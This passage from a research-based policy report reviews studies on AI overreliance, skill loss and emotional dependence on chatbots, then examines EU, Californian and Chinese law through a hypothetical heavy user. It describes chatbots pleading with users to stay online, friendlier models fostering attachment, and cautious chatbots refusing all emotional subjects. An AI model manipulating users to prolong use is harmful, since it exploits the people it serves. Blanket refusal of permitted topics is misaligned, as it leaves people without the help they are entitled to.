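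The results may differ from those of the programming experiment because people had to learn different things. Having a concept explained helps someone answer questions about it, whereas finding errors in code takes practice. Students who mainly asked AI to explain things kept their gains, while those who had it write for them produced better essays only while they had access to it. The tests had just five questions each, so they measured knowledge only roughly.

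Evidence over longer periods is scarce. *PAUSE* (2026) cites an analysis of 3.2 million interactions with a learning program over ten years. After ChatGPT appeared, students spent much less time on the kinds of problems AI could solve for them, and they did worse on related questions in later supervised tests. The analysis covers far more time than an experiment would, but it is hard to separate the effect of AI from other changes in those years, such as the pandemic.

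### Worse results right after AI is gone

*AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (Liu, Christian and colleagues, 2026) reports three randomised experiments, with 1,222 adults, on what happens in the first minutes without AI. Some participants worked on problems with a GPT-5-based assistant, which the researchers then removed without warning. Everyone worked on the last three problems alone.

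In the first experiment, former AI users solved 57 per cent of the final fraction problems and the others solved 74 per cent. But the researchers had excluded people who solved too few of the earlier problems, and weak participants with AI could avoid exclusion by copying its answers. In a second experiment, the researchers screened everyone beforehand without AI, and the gap was smaller, at 71 per cent against 77. In a third, on reading comprehension, theScores were 76 per cent against 89, and former AI users also skipped more questions.

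These adults presumably did not forget fractions in a quarter of an hour. They may have become used to instant answers, as Liu and colleagues suggest, and they lost no money by giving up because their pay did not depend on their results. The comparison group had also just had more practice. Nobody tested the participants again, so it is unknown how long the dip lasted or whether months of daily use would make it permanent.

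*Your Brain on ChatGPT* (2025), by Kosmyna and colleagues, is often cited as evidence of lasting damage. The researchers recorded the brain activity of 54 people writing essays. According to *The Comprehension Gap in LLM-Assisted Software Development* (2026), ChatGPT users showed the weakest connectivity between brain areas and felt the least ownership of their essays. They also remained less engaged when they later wrote without it, but only 18 people took part in that last session.

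Stanković, Hirche and colleagues (2026) argue in a published comment that the results could be interpreted more conservatively, and there are good reasons to do so. Less brain activity while a machine writes the essay may only mean that the person is doing less work. Showing a loss of skill would require evidence that the same people's unaided writing had become worse than a comparison group's, and 18 people are too few to establish this reliably.

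### Does losing an obsolete skill harm anyone?

If AI does a task better than people can, they might do better to spend their time on something other than maintaining the skill. Hardly anyone suffers from being unable to use a slide rule, for example. Van de Sande and colleagues take a similar view of colonoscopy and compare AI with calculators and autopilot. They consider reallocating skills unsafe only if institutions fail to preserve the abilities people need when automation is "absent, degraded, or misleading".

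The objection is right about tools that are reliable, always available and don't need checking, but not about AI that a person has to supervise. The programmers who used AI did worst on finding errors, the skill a supervisor needs most. Better models will make fewer errors, but the remaining ones may take more expertise to find.

It can also fail if the tool is sometimes unavailable. In an average of 20 randomised trials cited by Budzyń and colleagues, AI raised the adenoma detection rate by 8.1 percentage points. Suppose that this is correct and that AI really did reduce the doctors' unaided rate from 28.4 to 22.4 per cent. If a clinic has AI for a share *s* of its examinations, its overall detection rate in per cent is

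22.4 + 8.1*s*.

This exceeds the original 28.4 per cent only if *s* is above 74 per cent. A clinic with AI in every room would gain from it even though its doctors had become worse, but a clinic with AI in only half its rooms would lose. The exact figure is unreliable because of the Polish study's weaknesses, but the calculation shows why regular work without the tool matters more than a rare outage. Van de Sande and colleagues recommend practice with the AI switched off, which would reduce the loss. Bastani and colleagues note that the American aviation authority has similarly advised pilots to limit their use of autopilot.

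A worker may also need the skill to find another job. A claims handler who can work only with her employer's assistant is at a disadvantage if the next employer uses a different system or tests applicants without one. The employer gets most of the benefit from the assistant, while much of the harm falls on her. This argument weakens if every insurer adopts similar tools, because the skill then loses its market value even if she keeps it.

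Finally, a skill that seems obsolete may be needed to learn another. Liu and colleagues point out that a calculator can do fractions, but people who never mastered them will struggle with algebra. A trainee lawyer who never drafts simple contracts may likewise find it hard to negotiate complicated ones.

### From skill loss to ill health

None of the studies described here measured whether people who lost or failed to learn a skill became ill. Lower performance is not itself a health problem, so regulating it under occupational health law would also require evidence that it harms health.

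Job insecurity is the most plausible link between skill loss and harm to health. It is one of the five factors in the International Labour Organization's estimate of deaths from psychosocial risks, so its connection with disease is already established. A worker who knows she could not do her job without AI may have more reason to fear dismissal, and she may feel more strain when she has to answer for output she can no longer judge. Boredom is another possible link, but it comes from a job that underuses people's skills, which is a recognised hazard whether or not those skills fade.

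All these links except boredom require the worker to notice the loss, and the Turkish students did not. AI can also make work more pleasant. Contractor and Reyes found that students with access to it enjoyed the task 13 per cent more. In Shen and Tamkin's experiment, both groups reported high enjoyment, though some AI users said afterwards that they had been "lazy" or still had gaps in their understanding. Such regret is far from an illness. Skill loss might therefore not harm a worker's health for years, until an outage, a serious mistake or a redundancy reveals it.

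Skill loss among doctors is more clearly linked to physical illness in their patients than in the doctors themselves. Higher adenoma detection rates are associated with fewer later cancers, so patients could be harmed if doctors became worse at finding adenomas. Safety duties that extend to the public, like the Australian one, could cover this risk even if the doctors stayed well.

To show that skill loss harms workers, researchers would have to test the same employees' unaided skills and health repeatedly over several years. Depression can also impair performance, so they would need to establish that the skill loss came first. They would also have to compare people with similar workloads and job security, since an employer that introduces AI may cut staff at the same time. The study would have to cover many firms because a single firm is unlikely to have enough cases.

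## Does chatbot use make people emotionally dependent?

Emotional dependence is easier to link to health than overreliance or lost skill, because it concerns how people feel and whom they turn to for comfort. In several randomised trials, certain chatbots and conversation topics made people more attached to AI or more willing to confide in it. The trials found no clear damage to mental health, but none lasted more than about four weeks.

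### What dependence scales measure

Most studies measure dependence with questionnaires in which people rate how much they agree with statements about things like craving a chatbot's company, feeling upset when they cannot use it, or failing to cut down. *From Reliance to Overreliance* (Nguyen, Li and colleagues, 2026) cites one scale that separates dependence on AI for tasks from dependence on it as a relationship. The distinction matters at work, because an employee who agrees that she could not manage without AI may only mean that she needs it to meet a tight deadline.

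A high dependence score does not amount to a diagnosis, because the World Health Organization's classification of diseases has no entry for chatbot dependence, and so no agreed score marks the point where it becomes an illness. The classification does include gaming disorder, but only where a person has lost control over gaming and suffers significant distress or impairment as a result, normally for at least 12 months. A four-week trial would be too short to meet a similar criterion for chatbots.

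Heavy use, attachment and impairment can occur separately. A translator who works with an AI assistant for six hours a day is a heavy user but may have no attachment to it. A widower who chats with one for ten minutes every evening, and would miss it badly, is attached but may be coping well. A student who talks to a chatbot until three in the morning and then misses her lectures is impaired. Only the student has clearly suffered harm, but a study that measured harm by hours of use would rank the translator as the worst case.

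Nguyen and colleagues tested how often overreliance and harm occur together in 114 conversations donated by 110 adult users of Character.AI and Replika, two services known for companion chatbots. They looked for signs of overreliance, such as leaving important judgements to the chatbot or finding it hard to stop using it, and separately for harm to users or their relationships. At least one sign of overreliance appeared in 63.2 per cent of the conversations, but visible harm appeared in only 10.5 per cent (12 conversations).

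The sample is a small group of volunteers, and a transcript rarely shows what happened after the user logged off. The conversations also give little idea of how dependence develops, because half of the participants with usable timestamps had chat histories spanning about two and a half hours or less. But the gap between the two percentages is still a good reason not to count every sign of dependence as harm.

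### The MIT and OpenAI trial

The trial by Fang, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Extended Chatbot Use*, was a joint project of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology and OpenAI. The researchers asked 981 people to talk to ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day for 28 days. They randomly assigned each person to one of three topics and one of three ways of talking:

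- The topics were personal matters, non-personal matters, or anything the participant liked.
- Participants communicated by text, with a neutral voice, or with a more expressive voice.

The researchers detected no significant effect of the assigned topic or voice on loneliness, contact with real people, emotional dependence on AI or problematic use of AI. But participants who chose to use the chatbot more had consistently worse results on these measures, whichever group they were in. People who trusted the chatbot more, or found it more attractive as a social partner, also tended to report more dependence and problematic use.

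These two results are different kinds of evidence. The study randomly assigned who talked about personal matters, so the groups should have been alike at the start, and a later difference between them would probably have been an effect of the topic. But participants chose how long to talk. Someone whose relationship broke down in the second week might have become lonelier and used the chatbot more, even if the chatbot had no effect on her loneliness.

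The trial also compared only different ways of using ChatGPT. It had no group that went without a chatbot, so it cannot show whether using ChatGPT at all makes people lonelier or more dependent. With about 327 people per topic, it could have missed small effects.

A later analysis of the same trial, *Stumbling Into AI Emotional Dependence* (Shi, Fang and colleagues, 2026), found that conversation topic did affect a different outcome, participants' preference for talking to a human or an AI about personal issues. Participants said at the beginning and end whether they would choose to talk to each. A month of personal conversations reduced the preference for humans by 10.3 per cent and raised the preference for AI by 11.6 per cent. Open-ended conversations reduced the preference for humans by 5.4 per cent and raised the preference for AI by 9.5 per cent. Non-personal conversations changed neither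 preference much.

The two analyses are compatible, because a person may become more willing to confide in a chatbot without needing it or seeing less of friends. The change in preference might be an early step towards dependence, or a sensible response to finding the chatbot better at such conversations than expected. Four weeks of data are not enough to tell which.

### Varying how much a model seeks friendship

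A larger British study, *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (Kirk, Davidson and colleagues, 2025), varied how relationship-seeking an AI model's behaviour was. A relationship-seeking model jokes, claims to have feelings and experiences, tells the user more and more about itself and shows a personal interest in them.

The researchers used Llama-3.1-70B, a model whose weights are public. They adjusted its friendliness with a steering vector, a pattern of numbers added to the model's internal activity while it writes. A multiplier sets the strength, from −1 for the coldest and most formal version, through 0 for the model's ordinary behaviour, to +1 for the warmest. The "dose" in this study is therefore how friendly the model is, not how many hours people use it.

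In the main trial, 2,028 British adults talked to one of five versions for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks. The researchers also randomly assigned them to discuss either emotional and personal topics or British policy debates. The table compares the relationship-seeking versions with the relationship-avoiding ones. The first four outcomes are on scales from 0 to 100, and the last two are in standard deviations, a measure of how widely people's scores vary.

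| Outcome | Difference with relationship-seeking AI | Change over the month |
|---|---|---|
| How engaging the AI was | +7.4 points | Advantage shrank from about 11 points to 4 |
| Feeling understood by the AI | +10.3 points | Fell in all groups, faster with relationship-seeking AI |
| Sadness when conversations ended | +6.0 points | Rose in all groups, faster with relationship-seeking AI |
| Intention to seek AI companionship in future | +5.8 points | Compared at the start and end only |
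| Emotional health | 0.00, not significant | Compared at the start and end only |
| Social health | +0.04, not significant | Compared at the start and end only |

Kirk and colleagues interpret this pattern using a distinction from addiction research between liking something and wanting it. The two usually go together, but in addiction people may want a thing more while enjoying it less. In the trial, the friendly models lost much of their initial appeal, while participants grew sadder about parting with them. This sadness increased mainly in the last week, when participants were about to lose access, so part of it may be ordinary regret at losing something familiar.

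Attachment and the wish for future companionship were highest at a moderate level of friendliness, about +0.5, and the warmest version put some people off. The researchers compared their versions with 100 models released from 2023 to 2025 and placed the median 2025 model at about +0.28. Ordinary chatbots were therefore already fairly close to the level with the greatest effect, although developers have since changed their models many times.

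Repetition also seems to matter. In a second trial, 1,506 people talked to the AI once and answered questions a month later. Talking to a relationship-seeking model had no detectable effect on their wish for AI companionship. At the end of each study, participants could spend extra time saying goodbye to the AI. Of those who had talked to it for a month, 44 per cent did so, compared with roughly 28 per cent of those who had talked to it once, an estimate derived from the reported odds ratio. Participants were not randomly assigned to the two studies, so this comparison is weaker evidence than the comparisons between models.

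The researchers also sorted participants by whether their liking and wanting rose or fell. For 23.0 per cent, wanting rose while liking fell, a pattern Kirk and colleagues regard as a signal that dependency is forming. This figure is not the share of people who became dependent, and about a quarter of people would show the pattern if both trends went up or down at random.

The differences between groups are more informative. For every 23 people who talked to a relationship-seeking model instead of a relationship-avoiding one, one additional person showed the pattern. When people also discussed emotional topics, the increase was one person in every 11. These are fairly large effects on a possible warning sign, but nobody has established how often the sign leads to impairment.

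A month with a friendly model did not make people detectably more or less depressed, anxious or lonely than a month with a cold one. People who discussed emotional topics ended with emotional health 0.06 standard deviations worse than those who discussed politics, a difference that would move an average person from the 50th percentile to about the 48th. The emotional group ended about as well as people who had talked to the AI only once, so the difference may have arisen because political conversations did people some good.

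### OpenAI's estimate of heightened attachment

Chatbot companies can observe far more users than any trial can. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) reports that about 0.15 per cent of users active in a given week, or 150,000 in every 100 million, show possible signs of heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT, as do 0.03 per cent of messages.

To make the estimate, OpenAI wrote a detailed guide to what it calls emotional reliance and asked outside mental health experts to review its definitions. The guide separates healthy engagement from worrying patterns, such as an exclusive attachment to the model at the expense of real relationships, well-being or obligations. The company then looked for these patterns in real conversations. It calls the result an initial analysis and expects the numbers to change as its methods improve.

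OpenAI acknowledges that its system flags some people wrongly, and when a condition is rare, even a small rate of false alarms can greatly inflate the estimate. Suppose that 600 of every million users have this kind of attachment and the system finds 500 of them. If it also wrongly flags one in 1,000 of the other users, it adds about 1,000 false alarms. It would then flag about 1,500 people, or 0.15 per cent of users, when the true rate is 0.06 per cent, and only a third of those flagged would have the attachment. The published figure could also be too low, because a person can depend on a chatbot without writing anything that reveals it.

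Even a perfect count of such signs would not show how many users had a diagnosable problem, whether ChatGPT had caused their attachment, or how long it lasted. A weekly figure also differs from the share of users affected over a year, since different people may show signs in different weeks. The estimate does not separate use at work from use at home.

The figure is much smaller than the quarter of young American chatbot users who called themselves dependent on AI in the survey by Milton and colleagues. Part of the gap comes from what each measured, since the survey let people decide for themselves what "dependent" meant, while OpenAI looked for emotional attachment visible in a week's messages. The two numbers are therefore not interchangeable, and neither is a rate of illness.

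### From routine tasks to emotional support

In *Stumbling Into AI Emotional Dependence*, Shi and colleagues argue that emotional support from chatbots often begins by accident during routine use. For example, a worker who asks for help with a tense email may start to complain about a colleague, and the chatbot may respond with sympathy. If she finds this helpful, she may return for more. The paper makes a theoretical argument and policy proposals based on a review of other research. It does not follow individual people from routine use to dependence.

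In a survey before their trial began, Kirk and colleagues found that 33 per cent of participants had used AI for companionship, social interaction or emotional support in the past year, and 4 per cent did so daily. Far more of this use involved general-purpose AI such as ChatGPT than apps designed for companionship, so laws that cover only companion apps would miss much of it.

Experiments support the second half of this claim, that one good experience makes the next more likely. *AI emotional support is better only when chosen* (Shi, Fang and colleagues, 2026) reports two experiments in which people recalled a recent emotional event and said whether they would rather discuss it with an AI or with another participant. The researchers then randomly assigned them one or the other for a five-minute chat. Afterwards, 70.1 per cent of those who had talked to an AI said they would choose an AI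 next time, compared with 45.5 per cent of those who had talked to a person. Those who said they would choose an AI after talking to one included some who had originally wanted a human.

However, the human partner was a stranger, and participants stated their new preference right after the chat. The experiments therefore do not show that people would pass over a friend or a trusted colleague. The trial with OpenAI partly addresses the timing problem, because it measured preferences that had developed over 28 days. But it also relied on what people said they would do, and nobody checked whom they later confided in.

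*Self-Expansion Through AI* (Sahandi and Banks, 2026) analysed a survey of 467 British and American adults who used AI for social purposes, three-quarters of whom named a general-purpose chatbot as their companion. It used a statistical method to group people with similar answers into five types, ranging from those who treated the AI as a useful object to those who felt an intimate bond with it. Practical motives and companionship tended to occur together, and people could feel very close to an AI without believing it had a mind.

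This makes it risky to assume that a work tool cannot become a companion. But the survey questioned people only once, so it cannot show whether users move between the five types. It also recruited people who already used AI socially, and it did not measure dependence.

### Loneliness as cause and effect

Heavy chatbot users could be lonelier than other people simply because lonely people seek out chatbots. Suppose 200 people in a workforce of 1,000 are lonely. Half of them use a chatbot heavily, and so do 100 of the 800 who are not lonely. Half of the heavy users are then lonely, compared with one in eight of everyone else. A survey would find that heavy users were four times as likely to be lonely, even if the chatbot had made nobody lonelier.

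Following people over time can help to establish whether loneliness or chatbot use came first. Hedrih (2026), in *Turning to chatbots when lonely may exacerbate feelings of loneliness, study finds*, describes a 12-month study of adults in four English-speaking countries. It found signs that loneliness led people to seek companionship from chatbots and that this use may have made them lonelier. The study lasted much longer than any of the trials, but participants chose their own chatbot use, so other events in their lives, such as a move to a new city, could explain part of the result.

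Another trial, *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use* (2025), avoided this problem and included a group that did not use a chatbot. For three weeks, some participants talked to a companion chatbot for at least ten minutes a day, while others played word games. The chatbot had no significant effect on loneliness, social health or relationships. After one and two weeks, its users reported a stronger desire to connect socially than the people playing word games. This counts against the idea that a short daily chat quickly makes people lose interest in others, although the users might also have wanted company because they were missing it.

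Chatbots can also help people. *Can AI Help You Get Over Your Breakup?* (2026) tested a single session with a chatbot designed to change how people thought about a recent separation, and reported a sustained reduction in distress. Of those who used it, 61.7 per cent reported a sudden insight during the session, against 19.3 per cent of a control group that only filled in surveys. Some of the benefit may have come from receiving attention or expecting the chatbot to help. The chatbot also had one narrow task and a clear end, unlike an assistant that people can talk to all day.

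The benefits of general-purpose chatbots are less clear. Kirk and colleagues found that people felt slightly better right after talking to a friendly model than to a cold one, by about 2.5 points out of 100, but this advantage shrank over the month. In the experiments with assigned partners, people rated the AI's support clearly above a stranger's only if they had chosen the AI beforehand. An AI judge rated its replies equally empathetic whether or not people had chosen it, so the difference came from how people received them. An employer that replaced a human counsellor with a chatbot might therefore disappoint staff who wanted to talk to a person.

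A chatbot user can also feel better while losing touch with other people. *Emotionally intelligent AI chatbots improve mental health but destroy real-world social ties* (Petrova, 2026) reports on a study in *Psychology & Marketing* that described such a trade-off. If this trade-off is common, mood questionnaires would miss the harm, at least until the person needed those lost friends.

The strongest accounts of harm come from people who sought help. Zhu, Coifman and Jin (2026), in *Understanding Risk and Dependency in AI Chatbot Use from User Discourse*, used AI to analyse 2,428 posts from two Reddit forums, one about the dangers of AI and one about chatbot addiction. Trouble with self-control was the most common subject, and some users described dependence, relapse and attempts to recover. The posts show that some people suffer distress, but not how many, because people join a forum on chatbot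 addiction when they already suspect that they have a problem.

Trials of the general population could easily miss severe harm to a few vulnerable users. Nguyen and colleagues cite a lawsuit in which a mother alleges that her 14-year-old son became deeply attached to a Character.AI persona and withdrew from other activities before he died by suicide. The allegation does not prove that the chatbot caused his death, but researchers would learn little about such a case from an average over 2,000 monitored adults. Kirk and colleagues acknowledge this limitation in their own results.

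The evidence that chatbots can increase attachment is fairly good because it comes from randomized trials. The evidence that ordinary use damages health is much weaker because it comes mainly from people who chose how much to use a chatbot. The trials give no reason to expect a large average effect within a month, but they don't show what happens over several years or to people who talk to a chatbot for hours a day.

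### What is known about dependence at work

None of these studies examined employees using an AI system their employer provided. The nearest equivalent is the group in the OpenAI trial that discussed only non-personal topics, whose preferences barely changed. Office use may be similar where it consists of spreadsheets and summaries. But employees with an open-ended assistant can raise any topic, and open-ended conversations did change people's preferences in the trial.

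Work might make dependence more likely for isolated remote staff, or for anyone who hesitates to show weakness to a manager. But employees who know that the company can read their conversations may avoid personal subjects. None of the studies measured either effect.

Employers also control access to the assistant, so an employee could suddenly lose a familiar one when the firm changes supplier or dismisses them. When the companion app Soulmate closed, some users reported grief, anxiety and sleep problems, according to research cited by Nguyen and colleagues. The reaction to losing an office tool would probably be milder, because companion apps attract people who want a relationship. But a risk assessment could cover this possibility with little effort, for instance by planning to notify employees before a change.

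A company could learn more by introducing an assistant to some teams before others, chosen at random. Researchers would ask both groups about their sleep, their contact with colleagues and whether they felt a need for the assistant's company, both before the introduction and several times over the following year. They would also have to ask about chatbot use at home. If the early teams lost contact with colleagues and slept worse, that would be evidence of a hazard in how the company had organised the work. If they only grew fond of the assistant, that would be evidence of attachment but not of harm.

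## Which standards apply when the user is not at work?

Consumer laws, rather than an employer's duty to assess the risk, apply when a person uses a chatbot at home. These laws differ greatly in the evidence they require.

Marta, a hypothetical 34-year-old, talks to a companion chatbot on her phone from seven until eleven every evening. Over eight months she has stopped answering her friends' messages. She still goes to work and is not suicidal. She has not seen a doctor, so she has no diagnosis.

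### No employer, works council or inspector

Marta's employer would have had to consider how the work might affect her health if it had given her the chatbot for her job. A German works council could have demanded a say in how the employer assessed this, and a British inspector could have found the assessment inadequate. At home, her friends notice that she has gone quiet but may not know why, and nobody has a duty to look at how she spends her evenings.

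The provider knows far more than the user does. It can see how long she talks to the chatbot, it decides how the chatbot responds when she says goodnight, and it can detect even a small increase in loneliness by comparing her with a million other users. It may also profit from long conversations, which would give it a reason not to check for such an increase.

Four laws impose duties on providers. The table shows the words that matter most in each and what someone would have to show.

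| Law | Operative words | What someone must show |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, ban on manipulation | "causes or is reasonably likely to cause" significant harm | A manipulative or deceptive technique that distorts decisions, and serious harm that is at least likely |
| EU Product Liability Directive | "medically recognised damage to psychological health" | An illness, a defect in the product and a causal link |
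| California's SB 243 | "injury in fact" | No harm for the duties themselves; a breach and a resulting injury for a lawsuit |
| China's measures on human-like AI | "inducing emotional dependency or addiction" | The provider's conduct or signs of dependence, but no illness |

### The European ban on manipulation

The AI Act, the European Union's general law on artificial intelligence, bans AI systems that use subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques to distort people's behaviour. The ban covers a technique only if it appreciably impairs people's ability to make an informed decision and leads them to a decision they would not otherwise have made, and if that decision causes significant harm or is reasonably likely to. The ban has applied since 2 February 2025, according to *Prohibited practices*, a page by the German regulator Bundesnetzagentur. EUbusiness' *EU starts to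 enforce AI Act rules and transparency requirements* (2026) reports that the European Commission and national authorities began enforcing the Act on 2 August 2026.

Marta's lack of a diagnosis would not rule out a case, because an authority can act when harm is only likely. A manipulative technique would be harder to establish, since four hours of pleasant conversation is not manipulation. Suppose, though, that whenever Marta says goodnight, the chatbot replies that it will be lonely without her, and she usually stays for another hour. An authority could argue that this is a manipulative technique and that she would otherwise have gone to bed. It would still have to show that such replies are likely to cause significant harm. The provider could answer that trials lasting about a month found more attachment but no clear damage to mental health.

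Whether the provider must have intended harm is also disputed. Privacy World's *The European Commission's Guidance on Prohibited AI Practices* (2025) interprets the European Commission's *Commission Guidelines on prohibited artificial intelligence practices* (2025) to mean that the ban covers a purposefully manipulative technique only if the provider or deployer intends to cause significant harm. Under that reading, the ban would have little effect on a company that only wanted longer conversations. But the Act covers techniques with either the objective or the effect of distorting behaviour, and its preamble states that an intention to cause harm is unnecessary. The guidelines are not binding, as Bundesnetzagentur points out, so a court could reject the narrower reading.

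A second ban covers systems that exploit people's vulnerability due to age, disability or a specific social or economic situation. Loneliness is not on that list, so this ban would probably not help Marta.

### Compensation for a recognised illness

Product liability law requires manufacturers to compensate people injured by defective products, even if the manufacturer was not at fault. The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2024), the new Product Liability Directive, expressly includes software. Its preamble is somewhat stricter about psychological damage than the article quoted in the table. It refers to damage that is medically certified as well as medically recognised, affects the person's general state of health and could require treatment. Marta has no claim on these terms because losing her friends is not damage of this kind,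 even if she comes to regret it.

Suppose she later becomes depressed and a doctor diagnoses it. She would have to prove the illness, a defect in the chatbot and a causal link between them. A product is defective if it lacks the safety that the public at large is entitled to expect. Several rules would help her:

- Once she has presented enough evidence to make her claim plausible, the provider must disclose relevant evidence, which could include her usage data and its own tests.
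- If technical or scientific complexity makes the defect or the causal link excessively difficult to prove, the court must presume it once she shows that it is likely. The provider can then try to rebut the presumption.
- A warning does not make a defective product safe, so the provider could not escape liability just by telling users not to become attached.
- She normally has ten years from the product's release to sue, but 25 if the injury was slow to appear.

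Even the lighter burden of proof may be too heavy for a diffuse harm. Imagine that 4 in 100 people like Marta become depressed in a given year, and that the figure is 6 in 100 among those who use such a chatbot for hours a day. If the chatbot caused the whole difference, it caused two of the six cases, so the chance that it caused hers is one in three. More generally, if heavy use multiplies the rate of illness by *R*, the chance is

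(*R* − 1) / *R*.

This exceeds one half only when *R* is above 2. The directive does not define "likely". If the word means "more likely than not", Marta would need evidence that heavy use more than doubles the risk, or personal evidence such as messages showing how her condition worsened.

The provider could also argue that scientific knowledge at the time was not advanced enough for anyone to discover the defect. The test is the most advanced accessible knowledge, so a company cannot rely on its own ignorance of published research. But if only the provider has the data that would reveal the harm, and it never analyses them, there may be no research to publish. Governments can remove this defence. *EU Product Liability Directive* (2026), an overview by the law firm Reed Smith, reports that Finland will continue to exclude it, while Germany will keep it with an exception for genetic engineering.

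The provider could also argue that the chatbot's words were information, which the preamble excludes from the definition of a product. Marta could reply that the defect is in the software's design, which leads the chatbot to discourage her from leaving. A court may also reduce her compensation if she was partly at fault, and the provider would surely argue that she was, because she chose to spend four hours a day talking to the chatbot.

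The new rules apply only to products placed on the market after 8 December 2026. A correction published in May moved the date forward by one day. The 1985 directive still governs earlier products, and the European Union acknowledges that the directive's definition of a product created legal uncertainty about new technologies. If Marta's chatbot came out in 2025, she could use the new rules only if the provider later modified it substantially. A routine bug fix would not qualify, but an update that made the chatbot much more affectionate might, if it increased the risk in a way the provider's original risk assessment had not foreseen.

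Her rights also depend on where she lives, because a directive generally does not bind private companies until a member state has written it into national law. Less than four months before the deadline, Reed Smith counted three states that had done this and five, including Spain, with no known public progress. The German parliament was due to vote on its law on 8 October (Hausding, 2026, *Abstimmung über Modernisierung des Produkthaftungsrechts*). *Neues Produkthaftungsrecht* (2026), a news article of 1 December, reports that the German rules will cover apps and AI systems from 9 December.

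### California's duties without proof of harm

California's SB 243 imposes duties on operators of companion chatbots without requiring evidence that a chatbot has harmed anyone. The duties took effect on 1 January 2026, according to Gunderson Dettmer's *California SB 243*. The California Assembly Committee on Judiciary's legislative analysis, *SB 243* (2025), described the aim as protecting users from "psychologically harmful chatbot behaviors".

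Most of the specific duties concern suicide and minors. Operators must have a protocol for responding to suicidal thoughts and must warn users that companion chatbots may be unsuitable for some minors. As the law firm ZwillGen explains, after every three hours of continuous use they must also remind minors to take a break. Marta would not get the reminder that a 17-year-old who kept her hours would get at ten o'clock.

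The California Legislature's *California SB 243* (2025) lets people sue if a violation causes them "injury in fact". In American law, this phrase usually means the concrete harm a person needs to bring a case, so it may include harm that no doctor has diagnosed. Successful claimants receive their actual damages or $1,000 per violation, whichever is greater, so one violation for each of 1,000 injured users would cost an operator at least $1 million. But Marta would first have to identify a duty that the operator had broken. If the operator had followed every rule, her isolation would give her no claim under SB 243, though she could still try other laws.

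The law will also produce little evidence about people like her. From July 2027, operators must report each year on how they handle users' suicidal thoughts, and the report may contain only the items the law lists. An earlier version, described in the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 243*, would have required regular independent audits and public summaries of the results, but the enacted law does not. SB 243 therefore sets a very low threshold for evidence, but mainly for harms other than adult dependence.

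### China's rules on dependence

China regulates emotional dependence on AI directly. Its interim measures on human-like AI services took effect on 15 July 2026, as Duball reported in *China's regulation on AI companions takes force*. *China Introduces Rules for AI Companion and Emotional Interaction Services* (2026), by the law firm Latham & Watkins, summarises them in English. The measures apply to services for the public that imitate a human personality and provide continuing emotional interaction. Providers must not cater to users excessively, induce emotional dependency and damage their "real interpersonal relationships". They also must not design a service to replace social contact or induce addiction.

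These rules apply to Marta without a diagnosis. When a provider discovers signs of excessive dependence, it must prominently remind the user that the content comes from AI. A separate rule requires a reminder about time for every two hours of continuous use. Latham & Watkins list this as a measure for users who show signs of dependence, but in the full Japanese translation, シティユーワ法律事務所's *人工知能擬人化インタラクティブサービス管理暫定弁法* (2026), it covers everyone. Marta would therefore see her first time reminder around nine o'clock even if the provider noticed nothing wrong, though she might never see one if she took a break every 90 minutes.

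Under the measures, if Marta asks to log out at eleven, the provider must also stop the service promptly and may not hold her back by continuing the conversation. A chatbot that pleaded with her to stay could therefore break the rules without any proof of significant harm. Under the European ban, such proof would be the hardest part of the case.

Beyond this, the provider has to do little about her withdrawal from friends. GDN Online reported that the draft would have required providers to intervene when users showed signs of addiction. The final version requires a reminder when a user shows dependence, and intervention only in emergencies such as a threat of suicide or a serious financial loss. In those cases, the provider must also contact the user's guardian or emergency contact.

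A provider must assess the safety of its service before launch, after major technical changes, and when it reaches one million registered users or 100,000 monthly users. The assessment must cover how long people use the service and how the provider handles complaints. Provincial authorities review the reports each year and can inspect a provider that fails to carry out an assessment. Of the four laws, this one most resembles occupational health law, with the provider in the employer's role, but users have no equivalent of a works council to influence the assessment method.

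The fines are small. Even if a violation endangers life or health and has harmful consequences, the maximum fine under the measures is 200,000 yuan (about $30,000), or about 30 cents per user for a service with 100,000 monthly users. The power to shut down a service is a much stronger threat.

It is also unclear which chatbots the measures cover. Carnegie Endowment (2026) noted that the draft might apply only to AI companions or to virtually all chatbots. The final text excludes work assistants, customer service and educational tools that do not involve continuing emotional interaction. It is hard to tell whether this exclusion covers a general-purpose assistant that someone first uses for emails and later confides in. *人工智能拟人化互动服务的精准监管及其实现* (董 and 汪, 2026) criticises the unclear definitions and the use of a single criterion to identify vulnerable groups, and proposes taking users' mental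 condition into account. The special protections are currently for minors and elderly people, so Marta gets only the general ones.

### Adults' freedom to choose

Marta might object that her evenings are nobody else's business. She may have found her friends boring. Other adults spend four hours a night watching television or reading novels, and no law requires broadcasters or publishers to interrupt them. Treating her withdrawal as damage requires assuming that friends are better for her than a chatbot, which she may dispute.

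American and Chinese lawmakers have responded differently to this concern. In *价值嵌入与程序防御* (辛, 2026), Xin Yanyan of Fudan University compares laws in New York and California with the Chinese draft. Xin finds that the American laws let people decide how close they become to an AI and leave them to bear the consequences, intervening only in extreme cases such as suicide or self-harm. The Chinese approach treats users as vulnerable and their relationships as a concern for society.

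One reply is that protecting free choice can itself justify regulation. The European ban applies when a technique impairs someone's ability to make an informed decision. If the chatbot's pleading keeps Marta online, a rule against pleading makes it easier for her to log off, as she had already decided to do. Posts on chatbot addiction forums also show that some people want to stop and find they cannot. But a contented user and a trapped one may look the same from the outside, since both talk for four hours.

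The objection is therefore strong against a compulsory daily limit for adults, which would override the choices of contented users too, but weak against an easy exit, which leaves the decision to the user. A voluntary limit would respect choice even better. The Chinese measures require providers to offer time limits in a special mode for minors, and a law could require the same option for adults. Marta could then set a one-hour limit in the afternoon, when she is less tempted to continue.

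Monitoring also raises a privacy problem. A provider can measure two hours of use with a clock, but it may have to analyse very private conversations to detect emotional dependence. If the law punishes providers for missing the signs, they have a reason to analyse more of these conversations.

### Restricting a helpful service on thin evidence

Chatbots also comfort people, and the evidence that ordinary use damages health is weak. Strict rules could therefore do more harm than good. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Understanding the New Wave of Chatbot Legislation* notes that the right to sue under SB 243 has drawn attention because it could lead to large damages claims. A cautious company might respond by making its chatbot refuse all emotional subjects, which could be a loss for someone with nobody else to talk to late at night.

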